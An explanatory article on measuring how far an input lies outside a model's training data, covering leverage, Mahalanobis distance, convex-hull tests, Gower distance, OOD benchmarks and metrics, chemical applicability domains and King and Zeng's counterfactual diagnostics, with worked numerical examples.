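# Measuring how far an input lies outside a model's training data

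## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

A machine-learning model learns from a set of examples, its training set, and then makes predictions for other inputs. The training set is a sample from the training distribution, the process that generates the examples, such as one hospital's scanner or a camera trap in one forest. Extrapolation means predicting for an input outside the region the training data cover. An extrapolation score is a number that rises with an input's distance, in some sense, from the training data. Inputs that score above a chosen threshold count as outside. Statisticians, ecologists, chemists and computer scientists have all devised such scores, and Christopher Bishop proposed monitoring the novelty of a neural network's inputs as early as 1994.

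A separate score is necessary because a model's output does not reliably indicate when an input lies outside the training data. A fitted model is a formula that returns a value for whatever numbers go into it. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that neural networks produce predictions even for nonsensical inputs, sometimes with high confidence.

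This problem predates neural networks and arises even in simple statistical models. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, simulated data on one variable, X, with all the observations between 1 and 2, and fitted both a straight line and a quadratic curve. The two fits are almost indistinguishable between 1 and 2, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them, but they are far apart when extended to X = 6. A similar pair is the quadratic x² and the line 3x − 2.125, which never differ by more than 0.125 between 1 and 2 but equal 36 and 15.875 at 6.

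The confidence intervals that statistics programs usually report are little help here. They widen away from the data, but their calculation assumes that the chosen model is correct. In King and Zeng's example, the interval around one model's extrapolation excludes the other model's prediction over much of the range. They also proved, assuming only a continuity condition, that the farther an input lies from the nearest sizeable body of data, the more the prediction can depend on the choice of model. This result limits what the data can guarantee, but a particular model may still happen to be right far from the data.

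### Three meanings of "outside"

The input X = 6 is outside the training data in three senses: it is larger than any observed value, there are no data near it, and two curves that fit the data equally well give different predictions there. With more variables, an input can be outside in some of these senses but not others.

In the geometric sense, an input lies outside the training data if it falls outside the region the data cover. This region is commonly the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. Other methods use boxes or ellipses.

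Any such region can contain empty space, so a second sense concerns how sparse the training data are around the input. King and Zeng note that a point just outside the hull can be closer to a large amount of data than a point in an empty area inside it, though they expect this to be infrequent in practice. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that a model might then predict better at the outside point, but that points outside the hull should still be harder in most practical cases. An input can also be rare without coming from a different distribution, just as a very tall patient is rare in a hospital's records but is still one of its patients. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution.

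The third sense concerns the prediction. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, say that a model extrapolates on an input when many different predictions for it are equally consistent with the training data, the model's architecture and its loss function (the measure of error that training minimises). To illustrate this, they trained twenty networks of the same architecture on noisy samples from a sine curve, with inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2. They agreed more closely between 0 and 1, although there was no training data there either.

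That agreement is weak evidence that the data determine the prediction. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) examined two-dimensional data sets with gaps, where two classifiers can agree on every training example and disagree everywhere in between. Training networks from different random starting points produced essentially identical models, but a training method that rewarded disagreement found the alternatives. The third sense also depends on which models are allowed. King and Zeng's data constrain the prediction at X = 6 fairly tightly if only straight lines are allowed, but not if quadratics are allowed too.

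Under any of these meanings, a score also depends on the space used to compute it. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and moving it one pixel to the left can change most of them. Many methods therefore work in feature space, the space of the numbers a network computes for an input at some internal layer. But features can also miss relevant differences between inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training didn't require it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and a distance-based score separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance.

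### The eight-point example

Eight training points in the plane are enough to show how these meanings can conflict. Four of them form a small square near the origin, at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The other four form an identical square far up the diagonal, at (9,9), (10,9), (9,10) and (10,10). The first test input, the gap point (5,5), lies midway between the two squares, in the middle of the data as a whole but with no training points nearby. The second, the edge point (0,2), lies one unit above the training point (0,1) and slightly outside the convex hull of the eight training points.

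A method that draws a single region around all eight points tends to rank the gap point as safer than the edge point, while one that looks for nearby examples ranks the edge point as safer. The third meaning can't be applied yet because it also requires something to predict and a family of models to predict it with, and the example contains only inputs.

In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) work with models that predict the forces on atoms. They fit several clusters to the training data because, they warn, a single region may include gaps between distinct groups of atomic environments that the data doesn't support.

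### How researchers test a score

The standard way to test a score for how far an input lies outside the training data is to compute it on two sets of inputs that the model did not train on. One set comes from the same source as the training data. The other comes from a different source, usually another public data set, and its inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different distribution than the training data. The researcher then checks whether the OOD inputs score higher.

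Any threshold wrongly flags some familiar inputs and misses some unfamiliar ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

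Suppose four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two unfamiliar inputs score 3.5 and 5. That makes eight pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The input at 5 scores higher than all four familiar ones, and the input at 3.5 scores higher than three of them. The unfamiliar input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. The score that Li and colleagues tried on dogs had an AUROC of 0.537.

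AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 0.875 if the 5 became 500. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticizes this with an example of two imaginary detectors. The usual measures rate one higher, although the other separates the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs much more clearly. That separation matters to anyone who has to fix one threshold in advance.

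FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. With only four familiar scores, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 4. That threshold accepts the unfamiliar input at 3.5 and rejects the one at 5, so FPR95 is 0.5, a poor result even though the same six scores give a good AUROC.

Published values of FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, can measure two different things because papers differ on which inputs count as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts familiar inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts unfamiliar inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. In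 the worked example, a threshold that catches both unfamiliar inputs also flags the familiar one at 4, so this version of FPR95 is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The AUROC is the same whichever inputs count as positive.

### Near and far, new classes and changed conditions

A test result depends as much on the choice of unfamiliar inputs as on the score being tested. Researchers distinguish near OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far OOD inputs, which clearly differ from it. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of photographed objects as near OOD sets, with classes such as apples and bottles. Their far OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They removed more than a thousand images each from one near and one far set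 because the content overlapped with CIFAR-10.

Because ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied, researchers found no clear way to define near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets by content, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because of how the datasets were grouped, whereas on CIFAR-10 its greater difficulty is an empirical finding.

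A second distinction is between new classes (semantic shift) and changed conditions (covariate shift). A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct answer available for a photograph of an airplane, which belongs to a new class, but "dog" is still correct for a blurred photograph of a dog. In most work on OOD detection, the term refers to new classes, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), though some authors want to detect changed conditions as well. Yang, Zhou and Liu, in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), found no consensus on whether changed conditions should count as OOD. They object to counting them because a good model ought to cope with them.

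*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. An image of a meerkat would be near out-of-distribution (OOD), and an image of a house number would be far OOD. A kind of ape missing from the training set would be closer to the training data than either, but the usual tests leave out such cases.

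It is also unclear where changed conditions begin. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Someone has to choose where on that scale the images start to count as unfamiliar.

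### Separating data sets and predicting error

The tests so far measure whether a score can tell one data set from another, but people who deploy a model usually want to know whether its prediction is wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treated these as separate problems, but later work has often conflated them. Jaeger and colleagues explain that one test labels each input by where it came from, while the other labels it by whether the classifier got it right.

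The two labels disagree when the model correctly handles an input from changed conditions, as it does with most of the moderately brightened photographs above, and when it gets an input from the training distribution wrong. A score that perfectly detected changed conditions would reject every input of the first kind and accept every input of the second. With new classes, only the second kind of disagreement remains, because the model cannot be right about a class it does not have.

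A method can improve on one test by getting worse on the other. In the earlier example, the familiar inputs scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the model misclassifies the input that scored 4. A new method that lowers this score to 2.5 puts all eight pairs in the right order and raises the AUROC from 0.875 to 1, but it also makes the model's one mistake harder to catch. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found this pattern in a method named ViM, which got 71.6% of its gain in AUROC from separating misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

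Training can also make a classifier better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at ranking its own errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix model was better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar but worse at ranking its own errors on familiar images. They also found that adding an OOD score to a classifier's ordinary confidence helped noticeably with far OOD inputs but only marginally with near ones.

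Paplhám and colleagues explain why the tests should diverge even in theory. The best possible score for separating two data sets is the input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its probability under the familiar one, which doesn't depend on the labels or the prediction task. They also ranked fourteen methods by how well each detected OOD inputs and by how well each identified the model's excess error, the amount by which the model does worse than the best possible predictor. To estimate that excess, they used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The correlation between the two rankings (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated) was 0.18 with near OOD sets and 0.04 with far ones. On a data set of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. They measured excess error only on familiar images, so these results don't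 show whether error grows as inputs get farther from those images.

How far an input lies outside the training data is sometimes roughly related to the size of a model's error on it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) compared the probability that one model assigned to a molecular complex with the error of a second model that predicted how strongly the molecules bind. Of 6,223 complexes outside the training set, 75.8% had errors within the bounds of curves relating the two. The paper fitted the curves to samples of those same complexes, so the figure doesn't measure how well they would predict errors for new ones.

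Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested each candidate score in two ways. They compressed and stretched crystals of six chemical elements to see whether the score rose, and they measured the rank correlation between the score and the error in the predicted forces. One choice of features gave the best correlation of any single-model score, 0.654 on an unfamiliar data set, but failed to flag stretching in all six crystals. As the atoms moved apart, their features shrank towards zero, which was well inside the range of the training data. The researchers chose other features, which gave a lower correlation of 0.617 but detected both compression and stretching.

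## Leverage and Mahalanobis distance in linear models

Linear regression predicts a quantity by multiplying each number in the input by a weight, then adding the results and a constant called the intercept. Its traditional extrapolation score is leverage, which measures how much noise in the training data affects the prediction at a given input. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so we can compute it for a new input before measuring the true answer.

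To derive it, write an input as a column of numbers x, starting with a 1 for the intercept, and stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X. Suppose the linear model is correct. The measured responses are then y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the p true weights, including the intercept, and the errors ε are independent with the same variance σ². Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training set:

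b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

The prime means that rows and columns change places. Substituting for y gives b = β + (X′X)⁻¹X′ε, so the estimated weights differ from the true ones by a weighted sum of the errors. The covariance matrix of that sum is (X′X)⁻¹X′(σ²I)X(X′X)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and this simplifies to σ²(X′X)⁻¹. The prediction at x is x′b, so its variance is

σ²x′(X′X)⁻¹x = σ²h, where h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

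The number h is the leverage. If h is 0.25, noise in the training data gives the prediction a standard deviation of σ/2. A new measurement at x has its own noise, so the difference between it and the prediction has variance σ²(1 + h).

For a training example, h is also how much the fitted value rises when that example's measured response rises by one unit. Training leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to p, so their average is p/n. The leverage of a new input has no upper limit. A common warning threshold is three times the training average, 3p/n, though some statisticians use twice the average.

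Leverage takes little computation. Forming X′X takes roughly np² multiplications and inverting it roughly p³, but both happen only once. Each new input then takes about p² multiplications and doesn't require access to the training examples. X′X has no inverse if the model has more weights than training examples, or if one input variable is an exact linear combination of the others.

### Leverage as a distance from the mean

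Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, measures how far a point is from the mean of the data, scaled by the data's spread in each direction. With a single variable, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several variables, the distance M satisfies M² = (z − m)′S⁻¹(z − m), where z is the input without its leading 1, m is the mean of the training inputs and S is their covariance matrix.

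In a model with an intercept, leverage is this distance on a different scale. Subtracting the mean from every input changes the intercept but none of the predictions, so it leaves h unchanged. The centred variables each sum to zero, which splits X′X into two separate blocks: the number n for the intercept, and the matrix nS for everything else, provided that S uses the divisor n. Inverting each block gives

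h = 1/n + M²/n

If S uses the divisor n − 1, the last term becomes M²/(n − 1). With either divisor, leverage and Mahalanobis distance rank inputs in the same order, and leverage is lowest at the mean, where it equals 1/n.

The variance formula assumes that the linear model is correct, but it holds for any arrangement of the training inputs. Using h to judge how far an input lies from the data also assumes that the data form one roughly elliptical cloud. All inputs with the same M lie on an ellipse around the mean (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions), even if no training points are nearby.

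### One mean and one covariance in the eight-point example

The mean of the eight training points is (5,5). Each coordinate has a variance of 20.5, and their covariance is 20.25. The variance is therefore 40.75 along the diagonal through the two squares but only 0.25 perpendicular to it.

The gap point is at the mean, so M = 0 and its leverage is 1/8, or 0.125, lower than that of any training point. The edge point (0,2) differs from the mean by (−5, −3), which is about 5.66 units along the diagonal and 1.41 across it. Dividing the squared distances by the variances gives M² = 32/40.75 + 2/0.25, or about 8.79. Almost all of this comes from the short distance across the diagonal. M is about 2.96 and the leverage is about 1.22, above the warning limit of 3 × 3/8 = 1.125.

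| Input | Distance to nearest training point | M | Leverage | Above 1.125? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Gap point (5,5) | 5.66 | 0 | 0.125 | No |
| Training point (1,1) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.223 | No |
| Edge point (0,2) | 1.00 | 2.96 | 1.223 | Yes |
| (17,17) | 9.90 | 2.66 | 1.008 | No |

The point (17,17) is almost ten units beyond the nearest training point, but it stays below the limit because it lies in the direction where the data vary most.

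Leverage cannot detect the gap because the mean and covariance don't reflect it. A different set of eight points has the same mean and covariance as the original: four at (5, 5), two at about (5.7, 4.3) and (4.3, 5.7), and two at about (14, 14) and (−4, −4). Six of these eight points are within one unit of the gap point, yet every input has the same leverage under both sets.

If the response is linear, the low leverage of the gap point is correct, since the two squares determine a flat surface most precisely at their midpoint. If the response is curved, the low leverage can be misleading. Suppose the true response is (x₁ − 5)², where x₁ is the first coordinate, with no noise. The responses at the training points are 16 and 25, and the best linear fit predicts 20.5 everywhere. This prediction is off by 4.5 at each training point and at the edge point, but by 20.5 at the gap point. Later methods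 reduce this problem by fitting a separate mean to each cluster or class, and Gaussian processes extend the variance calculation to curved functions.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to estimate the properties of untested molecules. The inputs, called descriptors, are numbers such as molecular weight, and the output might be toxicity to fish. A model's applicability domain is the range of chemical structures and responses over which its predictions have a given reliability.

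Regulators sometimes rely on such predictions when they assess chemicals. In November 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on what information should accompany a model used in this way. The third of the five items in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* is "a defined domain of applicability". However, *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that 32 of the models that predict disruption of the thyroid hormone system, about 37%, had no explicitly defined domain.

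The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007) gives an example with one descriptor. A model predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight, using data on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its weight falls between those of training alcohols. Methanol is lighter than all the training alcohols and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

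All three compounds have leverages below the usual limit of 3p/n = 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, with 0.22 for pentanol, 0.87 for methanol and 0.95 for octanol. The rule is very loose with so few compounds, because the limit is above 1 whenever n is smaller than 3p, and no training compound can have a leverage above 1.

The guidance describes 3p/n as the general choice and defines p as the number of descriptors plus one. *KidneyTox_v1.0 enables explainable artificial intelligence prediction of nephrotoxicity in small molecules* reports a limit of 0.066 for 10 descriptors and 452 training compounds, which leaves out the intercept. Including it would raise the limit to 0.073. The four test compounds above the reported limit had leverages from 0.101 to 0.229, so they exceed both limits. Chemists also compute leverage for machine-learning models that are not linear regressions. For these models, σ²h does not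 give the variance of the prediction, and leverage is only a distance from the average training molecule.

A Williams plot shows each compound as a point, with its leverage on the horizontal axis and its standardised residual on the vertical axis. The standardised residual is the difference between the measured and predicted values, divided by the typical size of that difference. Points far to the right have unusual descriptors, while points far above or below zero have poor predictions. An untested molecule has a leverage but no residual, so the plot can only show compounds with measured values.

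The OECD guidance includes a Williams plot for a one-descriptor model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, with 86 training chemicals and 8 test chemicals. The warning limit for leverage is 3 × 2/86, or about 0.07, and six training chemicals and two test chemicals have leverages above it. A training chemical with high leverage can have a small residual because it pulls the regression line towards itself. The guidance therefore suggests that excluding such chemicals may be appropriate when building a model.

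A molecule with low leverage can still be outside the domain, because the descriptors may not capture what makes it toxic. Simple esters, for example, have a general narcotic effect on aquatic organisms. Placing a halogen atom next to the ester's carbonyl group makes the molecule react with large biological molecules and drastically increases its toxicity. If the training data included no such compounds, one could still have low leverage if its other properties were ordinary. According to the guidance, density methods can find gaps in the training data that distance from the centre misses. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) uses a density method that accepts an input if the estimated density of training data around it exceeds a cutoff.

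Regulators have not settled on one measure. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) prescribes no method for defining a model's domain. It advises assessors to disregard a prediction that is clearly outside the domain unless there is a valid reason to use it, such as when an experiment is technically impossible, and to look at other evidence of reliability for a substance near the boundary. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a Python library, lets users try eleven measures, including leverage, bounding boxes and nearest-neighbour distance.

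### How well domain measures predict error

A model can perform poorly even when nearly every input is inside its domain. *Diagnosing the Information Limits of In Vitro Drug Release* examined models that predict how microscopic polymer particles release a drug. Of 300 formulations, 297 had leverages below the limit of 0.150, but predictions for these were still weak. The paper attributes this to differences between studies and to manufacturing and structural details missing from the descriptors. Leverage is calculated from the descriptors, so it cannot reflect those missing details.

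Piazza, Poles and colleagues (2025), in *ADvisor*, tested established domain measures on regression models for a range of chemical properties and found that none was best in every case. They turned the comparison into a tool that helps users choose a measure for their own model.

In *LogPpred*, Piazza, Sortino and colleagues (2026) used that tool on a model of logP, a logarithmic measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in octanol rather than water. They tested leverage among other measures, but a composite measure did best. It combines a molecule's similarity to the training molecules, the fragments it shares with them, whether the model's prediction agrees with measured values for similar molecules, and how accurate the model was on similar test molecules.

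On 2,708 test molecules from the original data set, the mean absolute error was 0.28 for those inside the domain and 0.60 for those outside. On 652 molecules from a separate source, it was 0.62 inside and 1.08 outside. Predictions were more accurate on average inside the domain in both sets, but the average error inside the domain in the second set was slightly larger than the average error outside it in the first. These figures don't isolate the value of distance, because the composite also uses measured values and past errors.

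Similarity to known molecules, used alone, is more clearly related to error in group averages than for individual molecules. *ToxLens* (2026) divided test molecules into four groups by their similarity to the nearest training molecule. The AUROC for distinguishing toxic from non-toxic molecules rose from 0.77 in the least similar group to 0.86 in the most similar, although some types of toxicity did not follow the trend. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) gave language models example molecules in the prompt and asked them to predict the properties of others. The median rank correlation between similarity and error, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means further away, was only 0.21 with 30 examples and 0.12 with the largest number tested.

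A domain measure can also indicate when to distrust a model's estimate of its uncertainty. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, tested this with models that attach calibrated intervals or probabilities to their predictions. They defined the domain by similarity to the nearest known molecules and used test compounds that were either measured later than the training compounds or structurally separate from them. In most cases the uncertainty estimates matched the actual results better inside the domain than outside, where they often understated the error, much as the confidence intervals did in King and Zeng's example.

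The least encouraging results come from *MOOD*, in which Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) trained neural networks to predict material properties such as stiffness and refractive index, leaving out one group of materials at a time, such as carbides or cubic crystals. They then computed 15 scores from the networks' internal features to detect the omitted materials. Across 264 combinations of network, property and omitted group, the scores' average AUROCs ranged from 0.496 to 0.531. A score based on Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.513, barely better than chance.

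The scores were somewhat more useful for avoiding errors. Refusing the worst predictions first would improve on refusing at random. When Yu and colleagues had a model refuse the inputs with the highest scores, it achieved between 14% and 37% of that improvement, depending on the score. The low AUROC values are also partly excusable, because in 111 of the 264 combinations the networks' average error was no higher on the omitted materials than on familiar ones. In the other 153, distance-based and density-based scores detected the omitted materials better where the increase in error was larger.

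## Whether the input falls inside the convex hull

Leverage is a good guide only when the data form one elliptical cloud. The convex hull doesn't require this assumption, because the training points determine its shape. With one variable, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. For two variables, King and Zeng compare it to a rubber band stretched around nails in a cork board. Statisticians commonly say that a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. The simplest extrapolation score based on the hull is 0 for an input inside it and 1 for an input outside.

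### Testing an input without building the hull

One way to test an input is to compute every flat face of the hull and check which side of each face the input lies on. This soon becomes impractical, because the number of faces can grow as n^(k/2) for n training points and k variables. With 1,000 points and 10 variables, the hull can have on the order of 10¹⁵ faces.

In 2006, King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, showed how to test an input without finding any faces. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, so it is enough to ask whether suitable weights exist. For training points x₁, …, xₙ and an input x, the weights w₁, …, wₙ must satisfy

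w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = x,  w₁ + … + wₙ = 1,  and wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The input is inside the hull if and only if some set of weights meets all these conditions. Checking this is a linear program, which normally means finding the lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints. Here there is nothing to minimise, so the software only needs to do its usual first step of checking whether the constraints can all hold at once. There is one equation for each variable and one for the sum of the weights, so the example with 1,000 points and 10 variables needs 11 equations in 1,000 unknowns, instead of 10¹⁵ faces.

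King and Zeng report that the calculation takes seconds even with very large numbers of variables. They later learned that Kallay had offered a related solution in a little-known 1986 note. The hull had also been used with neural networks before their paper. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) traces this use to work by Courrieu in 1994.

The test still takes more computation per input than leverage does. Each new input requires solving a separate linear program over the training points, whereas leverage needs only a small matrix computed in advance. Discarding training points in the interior of the hull would not change any result, but identifying them can also take a lot of computation.

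In the eight-point example, the gap point (5,5) is inside the hull, since equal weights on (0,0) and (10,10) reproduce it. No weights reproduce the edge point (0,2). The second coordinate minus the first is at most 1 for every training point, so it is at most 1 for any weighted average of them, but it is 2 for the edge point. The line where this difference equals 1.5 separates the edge point from all the training points. A separating line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions) exists for every point outside the hull, and Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tests whether an image is outside by searching for one.

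The hull also excludes (17,17), which the leverage test did not. But like leverage, it fails to exclude points in the gap, because any convex region that contains both squares also contains the space between them.

Changing a variable's units doesn't affect the result, because the same weights still work. Adding a variable can move an input from inside the hull to outside, but never the other way, because it adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. Outliers in the training data can bring an outside input into the hull. For example, one mis-recorded training point at (0,20) would bring in the edge point (0,2), which lies on the line between (0,1) and (0,20). King and Zeng assume that researchers have already removed outliers.

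### Distance to the hull and Gower distance

A yes-or-no test treats an input just outside the hull the same as one far away. The distance from the input to the nearest point of the hull distinguishes the two. Computing it requires finding the weights, under the same constraints as before, that bring the weighted average closest to the input. The distance is zero for every input inside the hull. Unlike the result of the yes-or-no test, it depends on the variables' units.

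The calculation is feasible even for images, though slow. Yousefzadeh did it for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. To save time without changing the final answer, he began with part of the training set and added the rest in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. The point of the hull nearest a test image was typically a blend of only a few training images, 26 in one case.

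The point in the hull nearest the edge point is (0.5, 1.5), which is a weighted average of (0,1) and (9,10) with weights 17/18 and 1/18. It is 0.71 from the edge point. The hull's diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its points, is 14.14, so the edge point is outside the hull by 5% of the diameter.

Distance to the hull cannot reveal empty space inside it. King and Zeng therefore recommend a second measure, which counts how many training points are near the input. They measure nearness with a version of Gower distance:

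G = (1/k) × the sum over the k variables of |xⱼ − tⱼ| / rⱼ

Here xⱼ and tⱼ are the values of variable j for the input and for one training point, and rⱼ is the range of that variable in the training data. A Gower distance of 0.3 means the two points differ by an average of 30% of each variable's range. Dividing by the range lets researchers combine variables with different units, including yes-or-no variables coded as 0 and 1.

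King and Zeng report the share of training points within a chosen radius of the input. That share is high for familiar inputs, so the extrapolation score here is the share beyond the radius. As a rule of thumb, they set the radius to the data's "geometric variability", which they describe as roughly the average distance between pairs of training points.

The choice of radius can decide the result. The average Gower distance between pairs of the eight training points is 0.54. With that as the radius, all eight count as near the gap point, since none is more than 0.5 from it. But King and Zeng also note that geometric variability corresponds to the ordinary variance, which is half the average squared distance between pairs. Halving 0.54 gives a radius of 0.27. At that radius, no training points count as near the gap point, and four count as near the edge point.

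| Input | Inside the hull? | Distance to the hull | Share of diameter | Training points beyond a Gower distance of 0.27 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap point (5,5) | Yes | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Edge point (0,2) | No | 0.71 | 5% | 50% |
| (17,17) | No | 9.90 | 70% | 100% |

With the smaller radius, the two graded scores rank the gap point and the edge point in opposite orders. Distance to the nearest training example is a simpler measure of the same kind and needs no radius.

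### Why distance makes predictions depend on the model

King and Zeng base their case for measuring distance on their theorem about model dependence. The theorem concerns two models, g₁ and g₂, that give nearly the same prediction at some point x* in the middle of the data, or in the middle of a large enough cluster near the input. Both models must also satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which means that between any two inputs, each model's prediction changes by at most a constant (L₁ for g₁, L₂ for g₂) times the distance between them.

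Now move from x* to a new input x. The prediction of g₁ changes by at most L₁ times the distance, and that of g₂ by at most L₂ times the distance. At worst they change in opposite directions, so

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × ‖x − x*‖ + |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)|

The last term is close to zero by assumption, so the largest possible disagreement grows in proportion to the distance.

For example, the line 3x − 2.125 and the quadratic x² nearly coincide between 1 and 2, and they differ by 0.125 at x* = 1.5. Between 1 and 6, the slope of the line is 3 and the slope of the quadratic is at most 12. At x = 6, which is 4.5 away from x*, the theorem's upper bound on their disagreement is (3 + 12) × 4.5 + 0.125, or about 67.6. The actual disagreement is about 20.1. Two models can differ by much less than the bound or even agree exactly. The data alone cannot supply L₁ and L₂ for every model a researcher might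 have chosen. A similar condition on the true function leads to bounds on a model's error.

The theorem gives more direct support for measuring distance to the data than for the hull test, because it does not involve the hull. In the eight-point example, the gap point is 6.36 from the centre of either square, and the edge point is 1.58 from the centre of the nearer one. With the same two constants, the upper bound on disagreement is about four times higher at the gap point, even though that point passes the hull test.

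King and Zeng offer a separate argument for the hull. They imagine data on the foreign aid that countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three. Between those points, a smooth curve can bend away from a straight line, but it has to return to the observed value at three. There is no observation beyond four disasters to constrain the curve, so the same amount of bending can change the prediction at four more than the prediction at two. The argument is weaker when the gap between observations is wide, since the curve then has room to move far from the line and return.

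### Democracy and peacebuilding

King and Zeng developed these tests for "what if" questions in political science, where the input is usually a real case with one variable changed. For example, they asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. This input is outside the hull of their data because no autocracy resembled Canada in wealth-related and other measured characteristics. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 is inside the hull.

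They then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy. This produced 5,814 cases, each representing one country in one year, and only 28.4% of them fell inside the hull. The share was 53% for democracies turned into autocracies but under 18% for autocracies turned into democracies. Researchers who estimate the effect of democracy from all such cases together therefore extrapolate for most of them.

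Their second example was Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis's study of 124 civil wars since the Second World War. Doyle and Sambanis had found that the odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times higher with a multidimensional United Nations operation, one with extensive civilian tasks such as overseeing elections. Only seven of the wars had such an operation. To estimate the effect of these operations, the model has to predict how each war would have turned out with the UN variable switched.

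King and Zeng found that none of these switched inputs was inside the hull. On average, 1.3% of the wars in the data were within the chosen Gower radius of 0.11.

They also showed that the predictions depended on the choice of model. They added one term that let the effect of a UN operation vary with the length of the war. The old and new models gave almost identical predictions for all but six of the real wars. For the switched inputs, the two models' predictions had very little relation to each other. Where the old model gave a probability of success of 0.5, the new one could give almost anything from 0 to 1. In the new model, an operation multiplies the odds of success by only 1.3 in a war of negligible length, and by more in longer wars.

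The hull result on its own is less striking than it seems. The UN variable is either 0 or 1, so a weighted average can equal 1 only if all the weight is on the seven wars with an operation. Seven points span at most six dimensions, and the model has ten other variables. Changing the UN variable to 1 for a war without an operation was therefore almost certain to put it outside the hull, however ordinary the war was otherwise. Comparing the two models gives better evidence because it shows their disagreement directly.

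### The dispute over small samples

Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008) that the tests were too severe. They simulated data with randomly assigned treatment, so that treated and untreated cases came from the same distribution. In their view, switching a case's treatment in such data should not count as extrapolation. But with 100 to 1,000 observations and about ten variables, the tests flagged many of the switched cases, and they flagged more with fewer observations or more variables.

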